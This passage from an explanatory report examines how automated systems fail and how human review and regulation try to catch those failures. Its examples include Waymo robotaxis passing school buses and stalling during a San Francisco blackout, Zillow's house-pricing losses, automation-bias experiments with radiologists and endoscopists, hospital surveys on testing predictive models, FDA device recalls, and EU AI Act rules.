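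The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 incidents by late November, and Education Week (2026) reports that the count had reached 23 by late January. One of the later incidents had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes an empty Waymo in Austin that stopped correctly for a bus on 12 January. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past the bus. The November update could not have prevented this, because the software had detected the bus, stopped and requested help, and the error came from the remote worker who served as the fallback.

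In November 2026 the regulator opened a query into whether the recall had worked, because most reported incidents happened after the repair. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) also reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

Neither statement settles the question. The faulty version was in wide use for only about two months, while almost a year passed between the repair and the query, so most incidents could have come after the repair even if they had become less frequent. For example, if there had been 20 incidents in the two months before the repair and 25 in nine months of school after it, the monthly rate would have fallen from 10 to fewer than 3. Waymo's reply is weak because a citation requires somebody to catch the car and report it, and the first incident that Waymo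 found had not led to one. Schools were also closed for part of the time since March.

### Failures without a count of successes

A case report covers only the encounters that went wrong, so it can't show how often Waymo's cars pass school buses illegally. The total number of encounters could settle much of this argument between the regulator and Waymo, since 23 illegal passes would be a terrible record in 100 encounters but might be a good one in 100,000. Waymo says its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week, according to Education Week.

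The number of reported failures also depends on how closely the cars are monitored. Austin's school buses carry cameras that record passing cars, so the district could document violations that would go unnoticed elsewhere. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the regulator thought other incidents were likely. In June 2026 CNN found hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis had allegedly driven dangerously or struggled with obstacles. Waymo replied that the problems were largely isolated and most rides uneventful, according to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Because the fleet drives millions of miles a week, it could have hundreds of largely isolated incidents while most rides are uneventful.

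It is just as difficult to compare Waymos with human drivers from single cases. On 12 January, a Waymo and five human drivers passed the same bus. This doesn't show that the Waymo's behaviour was ordinary. Investigators examined this stop because a Waymo had passed the bus, and one stop can't show how often Waymos or human drivers do this.

A random sample of encounters from the cars' own recordings would be better evidence because it would include the successes, which would let reviewers calculate a violation rate. Case reports are still useful for finding causes. Even a precise violation rate would not have shown that the new predictions had disrupted an old feature, or that a remote worker had given the wrong answer.

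Case reports also overrepresent visible failures. A taxi in a creek makes the news the same day, while a cancer that a screening program misses may go undetected for years.

### A power cut and a whole fleet

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). In some cases, however, a car asks a remote worker for confirmation and waits for an answer. By early evening the requests were arriving faster than the workers could handle them.

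The timeline below combines a filing by Waymo (2026) to California's transport regulator, the city's response in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), and text messages published in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic lights go dark, and the cars cope without notable trouble |
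| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| 17:00 | Confirmation requests begin to far exceed the usual number |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out, and a stalled Waymo delays it by 40 minutes |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 18:00 to 20:00 | Reports of problem cars to the city reach their peak |
| 20:24 | Waymo's chief executive tells the mayor that all the locations he reported are clear |

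Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, so up to 64 needed someone to fetch the car. The total overstates the effect of the dark signals, because it includes stops in ordinary traffic jams. However, a car that blocked a junction for half an hour and then drove off would count toward the 96%. Waymo hasn't published the length and location of the stops. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company at first withheld the number of stops too, citing trade secrets. Waymo disclosed the number three weeks later.

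City records list 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. The city thinks 42 is an undercount because its staff were too busy to record everything.

When the remote workers fell behind, emergency services became the next fallback. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold, while handling about 40% more emergency calls than usual. There had been a warning six months earlier, when dispatchers called the same hotline five times during another emergency and got no effective response until the mayor texted Waymo.

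Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". That seems right, because requesting help is sensible for a single car but becomes dangerous when the same problem makes hundreds of cars do it at once.

A company that plans only for normal days can have too few workers when many cars need help at once. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, and each needs help 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average 10 cars need help at once, and 20 workers can answer all requests immediately more than 99.8% of the time. If a power cut makes 10% of the cars need help, those 20 workers face 100 requests. The shortage gets worse as the fleet grows if the company still plans only for normal days. A fleet of 10,000 cars needs about 130 workers for the same reliability, or 13 per 1,000 cars instead of 20, because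 chance variations partly cancel out in a larger fleet. In a power cut, those 130 workers would face 1,000 requests.

The stalled cars also blocked each other. The Center for Internet and Society (CIS) at Stanford Law School points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first. That is difficult if the software and the remote workers treat each car as independent.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that managers can step in sooner. It can also mark a region as having a power cut, and cars there then request confirmation less often. This should reduce the queue, but cars will cross more dark junctions without a human check. Whether that is safe depends on how often the checks caught mistakes, which Waymo hasn't published.

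The repair also applies only to power cuts. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo robotaxis got stuck in heavy traffic after San Francisco's fireworks, and some ran out of battery and had to be towed, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* (2026). Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports that at least a hundred of Baidu's driverless taxis also stopped abruptly in traffic in a Chinese city in April 2026. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argued in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that companies should have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. San Francisco wants companies to rehearse emergencies with the city, which would test the fallback with a whole fleet instead of one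 car.

### Zillow's house purchases

A shift that affects every case at once can also ruin a business that buys and sells houses. Zillow, an American property website, began buying houses in 2018 to repair and resell. It used a model to estimate what each house would sell for a few months later. In 2021 house prices rose unusually fast, and then the rise slowed. Zillow bought nearly 10,000 houses in the third quarter, but came to expect that many would sell for less than it had paid, and reduced the stated value of its houses by \$304 million. In November it announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff, so there was no fix to the model to evaluate.

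Errors in valuing individual houses mostly cancel out in a large portfolio. If each estimate is typically off by 10% and the errors are independent, the average over 10,000 houses will be off by about 0.1%. But if the model's forecast of market-wide price growth is 3 percentage points too high, it will overvalue all 10,000 houses by about 3%, and buying more won't reduce the error. Zillow could detect this error only as it sold houses, and by then it owned thousands.

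Buying at the model's price also affects which houses the company buys. Suppose the model's price is 5% too high for one of two identical houses and 5% too low for the other. The owner of the first is more likely to accept the offer. So even if the model is right on average over all houses, the company will overpay for the ones it buys.

The forecast was only part of Zillow's problem, although its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the unpredictability of house prices. Employees told the press that managers had raised offers above the model's estimates to buy more houses. A shortage of builders also forced Zillow to hold houses for longer than planned, so it had to forecast prices further ahead. Its rival Opendoor bought more houses that quarter without a comparable write-down, which suggests that Zillow's own decisions mattered a good deal. But Opendoor lost more than \$900 million in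 a single quarter when prices fell in 2022.

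## Experiments on human review as a safeguard

Most organisations that deploy a system rely on a person to catch its mistakes. That person can fail too, like the remote worker who told a Waymo that a school bus was not showing active signals. To measure how often this happens, researchers plant known errors in a system's output and count how many the reviewers catch.

### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

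Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite evidence against it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by asking 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

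| Radiologists | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every mammogram the radiologists rated came with a suggestion, so the study doesn't show how many of the 12 they would have got right alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that the system was simulated, so the results measure how people respond to advice presented as coming from an AI.

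*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested a real product with ten British screening readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without the software, then again six weeks later with its marks on the images. On the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. But on 14 healthy women for whom the software raised a false alarm, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%.

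In both groups, the readers recalled fewer women in the second round, which was always the one with AI. Part of the drop in sensitivity may therefore reflect a general reluctance to recall in that round. The eye-tracking results fit automation bias, though the change was small. On the cancers that the software missed, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without.

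Experience seems to protect people better against false alarms than against misses, because an expert can inspect a marked spot and dismiss it but has no mark to check when the software misses something. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries. When the software wrongly marked an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. Among very experienced readers, it stayed at 63%.

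*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task, and the evidence was much weaker when experts did work resembling their own jobs. The mammogram studies are an exception because their participants were radiologists and screening readers doing a familiar task.

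In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with AI. The estimates improved overall, but wrong AI advice led experts to abandon correct first assessments at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent. The 7% includes only these reversals, whereas the error rates of Dratsch and colleagues also include mistakes that the radiologists would have made without AI.

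AI support can improve average performance even if people follow its errors. Suppose software misses 10% of cancers, and readers' sensitivity on those cancers falls by 32 points, as in the British study. This lowers overall sensitivity by 3.2 points, so there is a net gain if the software raises their sensitivity on the other 90% by more than about 3.6 points. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, which used 150 mammograms, half with cancer, readers had a higher average AUROC with AI than without.

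### Attempts to reduce the bias

Showing reviewers where the system found its evidence can help them reject wrong advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues in which radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in 36% of 180 readings. When the software added a heatmap of the image regions behind its advice, this fell to 18%.

Radiologists who read the image before seeing the advice did little better. They changed a correct first impression to match the wrong advice in 34% of readings, or 17% with heatmaps. This weakens the case for the common recommendation to read first. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane calls reading first the cheapest available protection. It does leave a record of the radiologist's own opinion, so a hospital can count how often the software changes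 it.

Reviewers with general training in AI can also be misled by its errors. In a trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult ChatGPT about six fictitious patients. Those who received advice with planted errors had significantly lower diagnostic scores than those who received advice without them.

The design of the review task also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-generated labels and were less likely to correct a wrong label when the correction took extra effort. Reviewers will probably accept more wrong answers if accepting an answer takes one click and changing it takes ten.

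### Why people miss rare errors

Nearly half of the software's results in the British study were wrong, far more than reviewers would see in practice. This matters because people searching for something rare tend to stop looking sooner and to demand stronger evidence before they report it. In Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard Medical School says that misses rise as a disease becomes rarer, and that about 0.4% of women in North American breast screening have cancer.

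The same problem affects anyone who checks a reliable system. Suppose a digit reader makes 100 errors in 10,000 forms and a clerk catches 80 of them, leaving 20. A better version makes only 10 errors, but the clerk, who now sees one error per thousand forms, catches just 4. That leaves 6 errors, so the new version is still better. But the clerk checks as many forms as before to catch a twentieth as many errors, and gets very little practice at recognising them.

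One remedy is to plant errors. Airport security equipment does this by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of bags. Planted errors make targets less rare and let managers measure how many the reviewers catch. They test for unforeseen failures less well, because someone has to think of each error before planting it.

### Doctors who got used to AI

During colonoscopies, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced software to mark suspected growths on the screen. The software switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so some colonoscopies were still done without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the software arrived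 and the three months after. The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This was an observational study, so another change at the same time could have caused the fall. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the patients differed between the two periods and that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but other differences may remain. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27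 years' experience could lose a skill in three months; they may just have changed their habits.

Two other studies found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after it. Inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9% of patients before, 39.5% during and 36.3% after, but their before and after results were about the same once adjusted for differences between patients.

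The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a somewhat smaller loss than the one in Poland. For the experienced doctors, the largest fall within the confidence interval is from 28.3% to about 23%, or roughly 5 points, compared with 6.0 points in Poland. The Polish doctors were also still using the software on other days, whereas Pedersen and colleagues measured performance after taking it away and suggest that the effect may be temporary. But Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a centre that had AI in half of its rooms for three years, and detection in the other rooms did not decline. The doctors' growing experience could have hidden some loss of skill. A trial that assigned doctors at random to work with or without AI, then tested all of them without it, would give a clearer answer.

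### When both make the same mistake

Adding a second check helps most when it fails on different cases. If a system is wrong with probability $p$, a person is wrong with probability $q$, and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, then the chance that both are wrong is

$$pq + \rho\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}.$$

Take 1,000 cancers, of which software misses 100 and a radiologist also misses 100. If either one can have a woman recalled, a cancer goes undetected only when both miss it. The second and third rows below use the miss rates that Taib and colleagues found on the software's missed cancers, 29% without AI and 61% with it:

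| Situation | Correlation | Both miss | Joint error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 0 | 10 | 1.0% |
| The same cancers are hard for both | 0.21 | 29 | 2.9% |
| The radiologist also sees the software's result | 0.57 | 61 | 6.1% |

The software and the radiologist each miss 10% of cancers in every row, yet the joint error rate in the last row is six times that in the first. Multiplying the two error rates gives the correct joint rate only in the first row. Hiding the software's result until the radiologist has made a final decision prevents it from influencing that decision, but some cancers are still hard for both to detect. False alarms overlapped too. Reading alone, the British readers wanted to recall 79% of the healthy women for whom the software had raised a false alarm, although the researchers had chosen unusually difficult images.

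Distribution shift can raise the correlation further. If a new scanner blurs every form, both the digit reader and the clerk will make more errors, and on the same forms.

### Learning to defer

The abstention rules in the statistical theory compare a system's chance of error with a fixed cost of asking a person. Learning to defer also takes into account that the person may be wrong, and that people find some cases easier than others. The system passes a case $x$ to a person when

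$$P(\text{person right} \mid x) - c > P(\text{system right} \mid x),$$

where $c$ is the cost of the person's time as a fraction of the cost of an error.

If a clerk's reading costs five cents and an error costs one dollar, $c$ is 0.05. Suppose the system has a 90% chance of reading a faint seven correctly and a clerk has a 97% chance. Subtracting $c$ from the clerk's chance gives 0.92, which is more than 0.90, so the system sends the seven to the clerk. For an ambiguous loop, the chances might be 55% and 58%. Subtracting $c$ then gives 0.53, which is less than 0.55, so the system reads the loop itself. The ordinary abstention rule would have sent both to a clerk.

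To train such a system, developers need past cases with both the correct answer and the person's answer. They can train the classifier and the deferral rule together, which focuses the classifier on cases that people find hard. Researchers usually evaluate the system by simulation, using decisions that people made without AI and assuming that they would decide the same way after the system deferred to them.

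Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 American clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute breathing failure and decided whether to treat each of three possible causes. They did the first cases alone. After that, one group saw all the AI's predictions, and for the other group the AI withheld its wrong ones and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician. These are the results for predictions that the AI would withhold:

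| | Treatment accuracy | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

A simulation would have put accuracy with deferral at the full 62%, 12 points higher than when clinicians saw the wrong predictions. The actual gain was 5 points. The remaining 7-point gap in accuracy could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. When the AI gave no prediction for a disease, clinicians may have assumed the patient didn't have it, even though they had to confirm beforehand that a missing prediction didn't mean this. Clinicians who had used similar tools before showed almost no rise in missed treatments, but they also differed from the others in age and profession.

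The test favored deferral in one respect, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, and a real system would not have those diagnoses.

A deferral rule can also go out of date when the person's skill changes. Suppose that when the developers collected the data, doctors were right on 80% of some type of case and the system on 75%. If the doctors' accuracy later falls to 70%, the system will keep sending them cases that it would handle better itself. New data can also make the rule overestimate the system's accuracy, as happened with the altered brain recordings. To keep both estimates current, an organisation can have people and the system independently answer the same small random sample of new cases, then establish the correct answers.

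### Three ways to use a reviewer

A person who reviews everything can take as long as each case needs, but this saves little labour. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports median reading times in the British study of 25 seconds for images without marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more. Reviewing everything is the arrangement with the most experimental evidence, and the mammogram studies show that a reviewer who looks at every case can still miss errors.

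A person who reviews only flagged cases can spend longer on each one and encounters errors more often. Suppose a system makes 200 errors in 10,000 cases and flags 1,000 cases, which contain 120 of the errors. A reviewer who catches 80% of those 120 leaves 104 of the 200 errors uncaught. Someone who reviewed all 10,000 cases and caught half of the errors would leave 100, but would have to read ten times as many cases. Nobody sees the 80 errors in the unflagged cases when only flagged cases are reviewed, so the organisation needs to check a random sample of the unflagged cases. Flagging also makes rare targets only somewhat less rare. Wolfe calculates that if software removed half of the women from a radiologist's list, the share with cancer among the rest would rise only from 0.4% to 0.8%. The deferral experiment is the closest test of this arrangement, but its clinicians still saw every patient.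 MASAI combined the two approaches by having one radiologist read most mammograms and two read those with the highest scores.

A person who takes over in an emergency may have only seconds. When Uber's software finally predicted the collision in Tempe, the car was about 24 metres from Elaine Herzberg, less than its braking distance, so even a driver who reacted instantly to a warning then could not have stopped in time. To prevent the collision, the employee would have had to watch the road continuously for an event that almost never happened. Remote staff don't solve the lack of time if many cars need help at once, as in San Francisco's power cut. The evidence on human takeover comes mainly from accidents, which show how it can fail but not how often it succeeds.

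## Surveys, audits and rules for deployment

To choose among these kinds of review, a hospital needs to know how often a system is wrong about the hospital's own patients. Surveys show how many American hospitals have tried to measure this.

### How many hospitals test their models

The American Hospital Association surveys US hospitals about their information technology every year, and asks whoever knows most about it to respond. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed the 2023 answers from 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota. Of those, 61% had tested their models' accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested for bias. Testing was more common at hospitals that built their own models, had higher profit margins or belonged to a larger health system, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models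 for accuracy, bias*.

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) and *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) both analyze the 2024 survey but give different figures.

| Done for most or all models | Chang and colleagues (1,587 hospitals) | Everson and colleagues (1,752 hospitals) |
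|---|---|---|
| Tested for accuracy | 71% | 66% |
| Tested for bias | 57% | 53% |
| Monitored after installation | 58% | 53% |

The second column is lower because Everson and colleagues also counted hospitals whose models run outside the electronic health record, and few of those hospitals seem to test most of their models. In their analysis, a third of hospitals did none of the three things for most of their models, and 47% did all three.

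Accuracy testing has become more common since 2023, when Chang and colleagues put it at 63%. In 2024, only about 3% of hospitals said they tested none of their models for accuracy, but 15% didn't know whether anyone had tested them, and 18% didn't know whether anyone monitored them.

These figures probably overstate how much testing hospitals do. Only 2,253 of 4,376 hospitals (51.5%) answered the 2024 survey. The researchers weighted the answers for size, ownership and location, but hospitals that take testing seriously may be more willing to answer questions about it. If the hospitals that didn't answer tested at half the rate of those that did, the 66% would fall to about 50%. The survey also doesn't set a standard for a test, so a hospital that checked 20 patients can give the same answer as one that checked 20,000.

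Meanwhile, hospitals' use of generative AI has grown quickly. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI in 2025 and 77% used generative AI. They describe the 77% as more than double the 2024 rate, but the 2024 survey counted only generative AI built into the health record. On that definition, use rose from 32% to 61%. In 2024, 61% of hospitals that did just one of the three kinds of check already used generative AI, compared with 40% of those that did all three.

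### Recalls and missing evidence

Recall audits come closer to showing whether testing helps. Most AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that this route doesn't require a prospective study in people. They matched 950 AI devices to recall records and found 182 recalls of 60 devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate for all 510(k) devices. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

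Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices, most of which would also be in the earlier audit:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices without a study were recalled at three times the rate of devices with one, but much of this gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other differences between devices. For a typical device with no reported problems, they estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a study and 3.7% with one. Both estimates are very uncertain because only 43 devices were recalled. For devices with no information about a study, the adjusted risk was 1.39 times the risk for those with one, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 3.52.

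The type of product mattered more. Products that combine software with a physical device had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone, so some of these recalls may have had nothing to do with a model. But the adjustment may hide part of a real effect, because it holds constant the problems that users reported after the device went on sale, and poor testing may have caused those problems. The audits therefore give a reason to suspect devices without clinical studies, but they don't establish that a study would have prevented the recalls.

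The recall rate also excludes faults that nobody notices, such as mammogram scores that are too low on one make of machine. Even among the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no matching problem report in the American or European databases that Ren and colleagues searched.

### Approving changes in advance

Retraining an out-of-date model in a medical device changes the device, so the manufacturer may have to submit a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To reduce repeated applications, the FDA lets companies include a predetermined change control plan in the original application. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA's final guidance for AI devices, recommends that the plan describe the changes the company intends to make, explain how it will develop, test and install them, and assess their effects.

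Suppose a company that makes mammography software expects clinics to buy a new model of X-ray machine. In its plan, the company might commit to retraining the software on 20,000 images from that machine and testing the new version on 500 cancers not used in training. It would release the new version only if sensitivity was within 5 percentage points of the old version's on every machine. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make this change without applying again. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that other changes may still need a new submission.

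In its draft guidance for all devices, *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices*, the FDA asks for plans with "only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated", as quoted in King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices*. A plan therefore can't be a general permission to improve the product. The guidance was still a draft in May 2026.

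Few companies have used predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). Carvalho (2025) counted 1,016 authorised AI devices by the end of 2024, of which 15 had a plan. A low share was to be expected, because many of the others predate the policy. But newer research, reported by Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, found that most manufacturers still had no plan.

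A plan authorises a company to repair its model, but the company needs monitoring to detect when a repair is necessary. The British medicines regulator tested plans and monitoring together in simulated scenarios. The NHS's *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* concludes that the two can work well together if monitoring both triggers a change and checks its effect. The company also needs fresh test cases from time to time. If it keeps adjusting a model until the model passes on the same 500 cancers, the result no longer shows how well the model will work on new patients.

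### Who should monitor

In autumn 2025 the FDA asked for advice on measuring how AI devices perform in use. According to Medical Device Network (2025), the agency had noted that companies mostly evaluate these devices on past data or fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions in a clinic change. The FDA received more than 100 replies, and MedTech Dive describes a split between manufacturers, hospitals and patients.

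Manufacturers mostly opposed new rules. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports their argument that quality regulations already require them to collect feedback, handle complaints and correct faulty products. One trade group, the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, added that locked models, which don't change by themselves, may not need monitoring after sale. The London mammography study is a counterexample, since its locked model flagged far too many women for recall after the images changed.

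Hospitals wanted monitoring but thought manufacturers should do it. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) told the FDA that hospitals often can't see enough of a model's workings to find its flaws. It also pointed out that the FDA's form for reporting problems has categories for malfunction, injury and death, but none for a mismatch between the training data and a hospital's patients.

The manufacturer and the hospital need each other's information to audit a model, because the manufacturer knows which machines and patients supplied the training data and the hospital knows what happened to its own patients. The Swiss mammography programme, for example, couldn't have learned from its own records which machines had supplied the training images.

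A joint method for evaluating AI devices in real use may come from ECRI, a nonprofit that works on medical device safety. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that the FDA has given ECRI a contract to help develop one. ECRI's president, Marcus Schabacker, announced this on 18 November and said he was looking for hospitals to take part, but gave no timetable. ECRI's existing network for reporting device problems now also accepts reports about AI, and these have begun to arrive.

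### When nobody can test every input

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper states that it is an early request for comments and sets no policy. MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market yet used generative AI in a regulated way.

The FDA is concerned that a generative AI device may accept so many different inputs that the usual testing on a representative sample becomes impractical. It is considering assessing competence roughly as medical boards assess doctors instead (Eglovitch, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, 2026). The first stage would be benchmark tests of clinical knowledge, analysis, safety behaviour, communication, and performance across different populations (Digital Health Insights, *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI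 medical devices*, 2026). The second stage would confirm performance in realistic conditions. The methods range from tests on past patient data to silent running to a randomised trial, and riskier devices would need stronger evidence (Mondaq, *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). Risk would depend on how far the device acts on its own and how much harm a wrong output could do.

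Both a digit reader and an assistant that accepts any question have too many possible inputs to test them all. Testing still works for the digit reader because a random sample of forms represents the forms that will arrive later. For the assistant, nobody knows what users will ask, so there is no population to sample from and a benchmark score doesn't put a limit on the error rate in use.

Examinations work for doctors partly because someone who can answer a hard question can usually answer an easier version of it. Language models are less predictable. They often answer a question correctly and then fail when a tester rewords it, so a useful examination would have to repeat and reword its questions. Silent running is more informative about a particular hospital because it uses the questions that staff there ask. A narrow intended use would also help, because testers would again have a population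 they could sample.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the agency has suggested this trade-off before but has been reluctant to make it. It would be a poor trade-off for rare, severe errors, because monitoring finds them only after they have harmed patients. Monitoring also has to cover changes the manufacturer didn't make, since many of these devices will depend on a model that another company can update.

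Comments on the FDA's discussion paper about generative AI in medical devices closed on 19 October. The agency received hundreds, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Covington, 2026) warns that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA released its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later.

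### European law and stated operating conditions

The European Union's AI Act classes many uses outside medicine, such as recruitment and credit scoring, as high-risk. The provider of a high-risk system must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, state that level in the instructions, and collect data on performance for as long as the system is in use. The organisation that uses the system must assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it runs, and suspend its use if it appears to present a risk. The Act doesn't set a numerical minimum for accuracy, so its practical effect depends mostly on technical standards and on how regulators interpret "appropriate".

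As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. An organisation therefore needs to check the amended text before relying on either set of dates.

Road and aviation standards focus more on the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions a system is designed for. California requires companies that apply to run driverless cars to specify this domain. Under UL 4600, a voluntary American standard, developers write an argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe within its domain and responds safely when it leaves that domain. For aircraft, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance in 2024 under which developers define the range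 of inputs for a machine learning component and show that the training and test data cover that range.

A system's domain sometimes has to be defined very narrowly. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a racing drone that beat the Swiss champion by half a second. When the organisers changed the track slightly, human champions easily beat the drone. Defining its domain as "indoor drone racing" would have been accurate but too broad to be useful, because the system had learned only one track.

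### A deployment sequence

The evidence and guidance support each step in the following order of work, but none of the sources here reports a trial of the whole sequence. The example is a clinic that wants software to help read mammograms.

1. Define the domain. The clinic writes down which patients, machines and software version the system will cover, and what staff will do with its output. Schabacker advises buyers to ask first whether a product solves a problem that staff really have, and then whose data the supplier used to develop and test it.
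2. Validate locally. Staff run the software on past mammograms with known outcomes and count the errors separately for each machine. With 100 cancers, a measured sensitivity of 85% is uncertain by about 7 points.
3. Run it silently on new patients. This can expose a faulty data connection or a new machine that the old images didn't include. After 1,000 mammograms, the clinic can measure a flag rate of 5% to within about 1.4 points.
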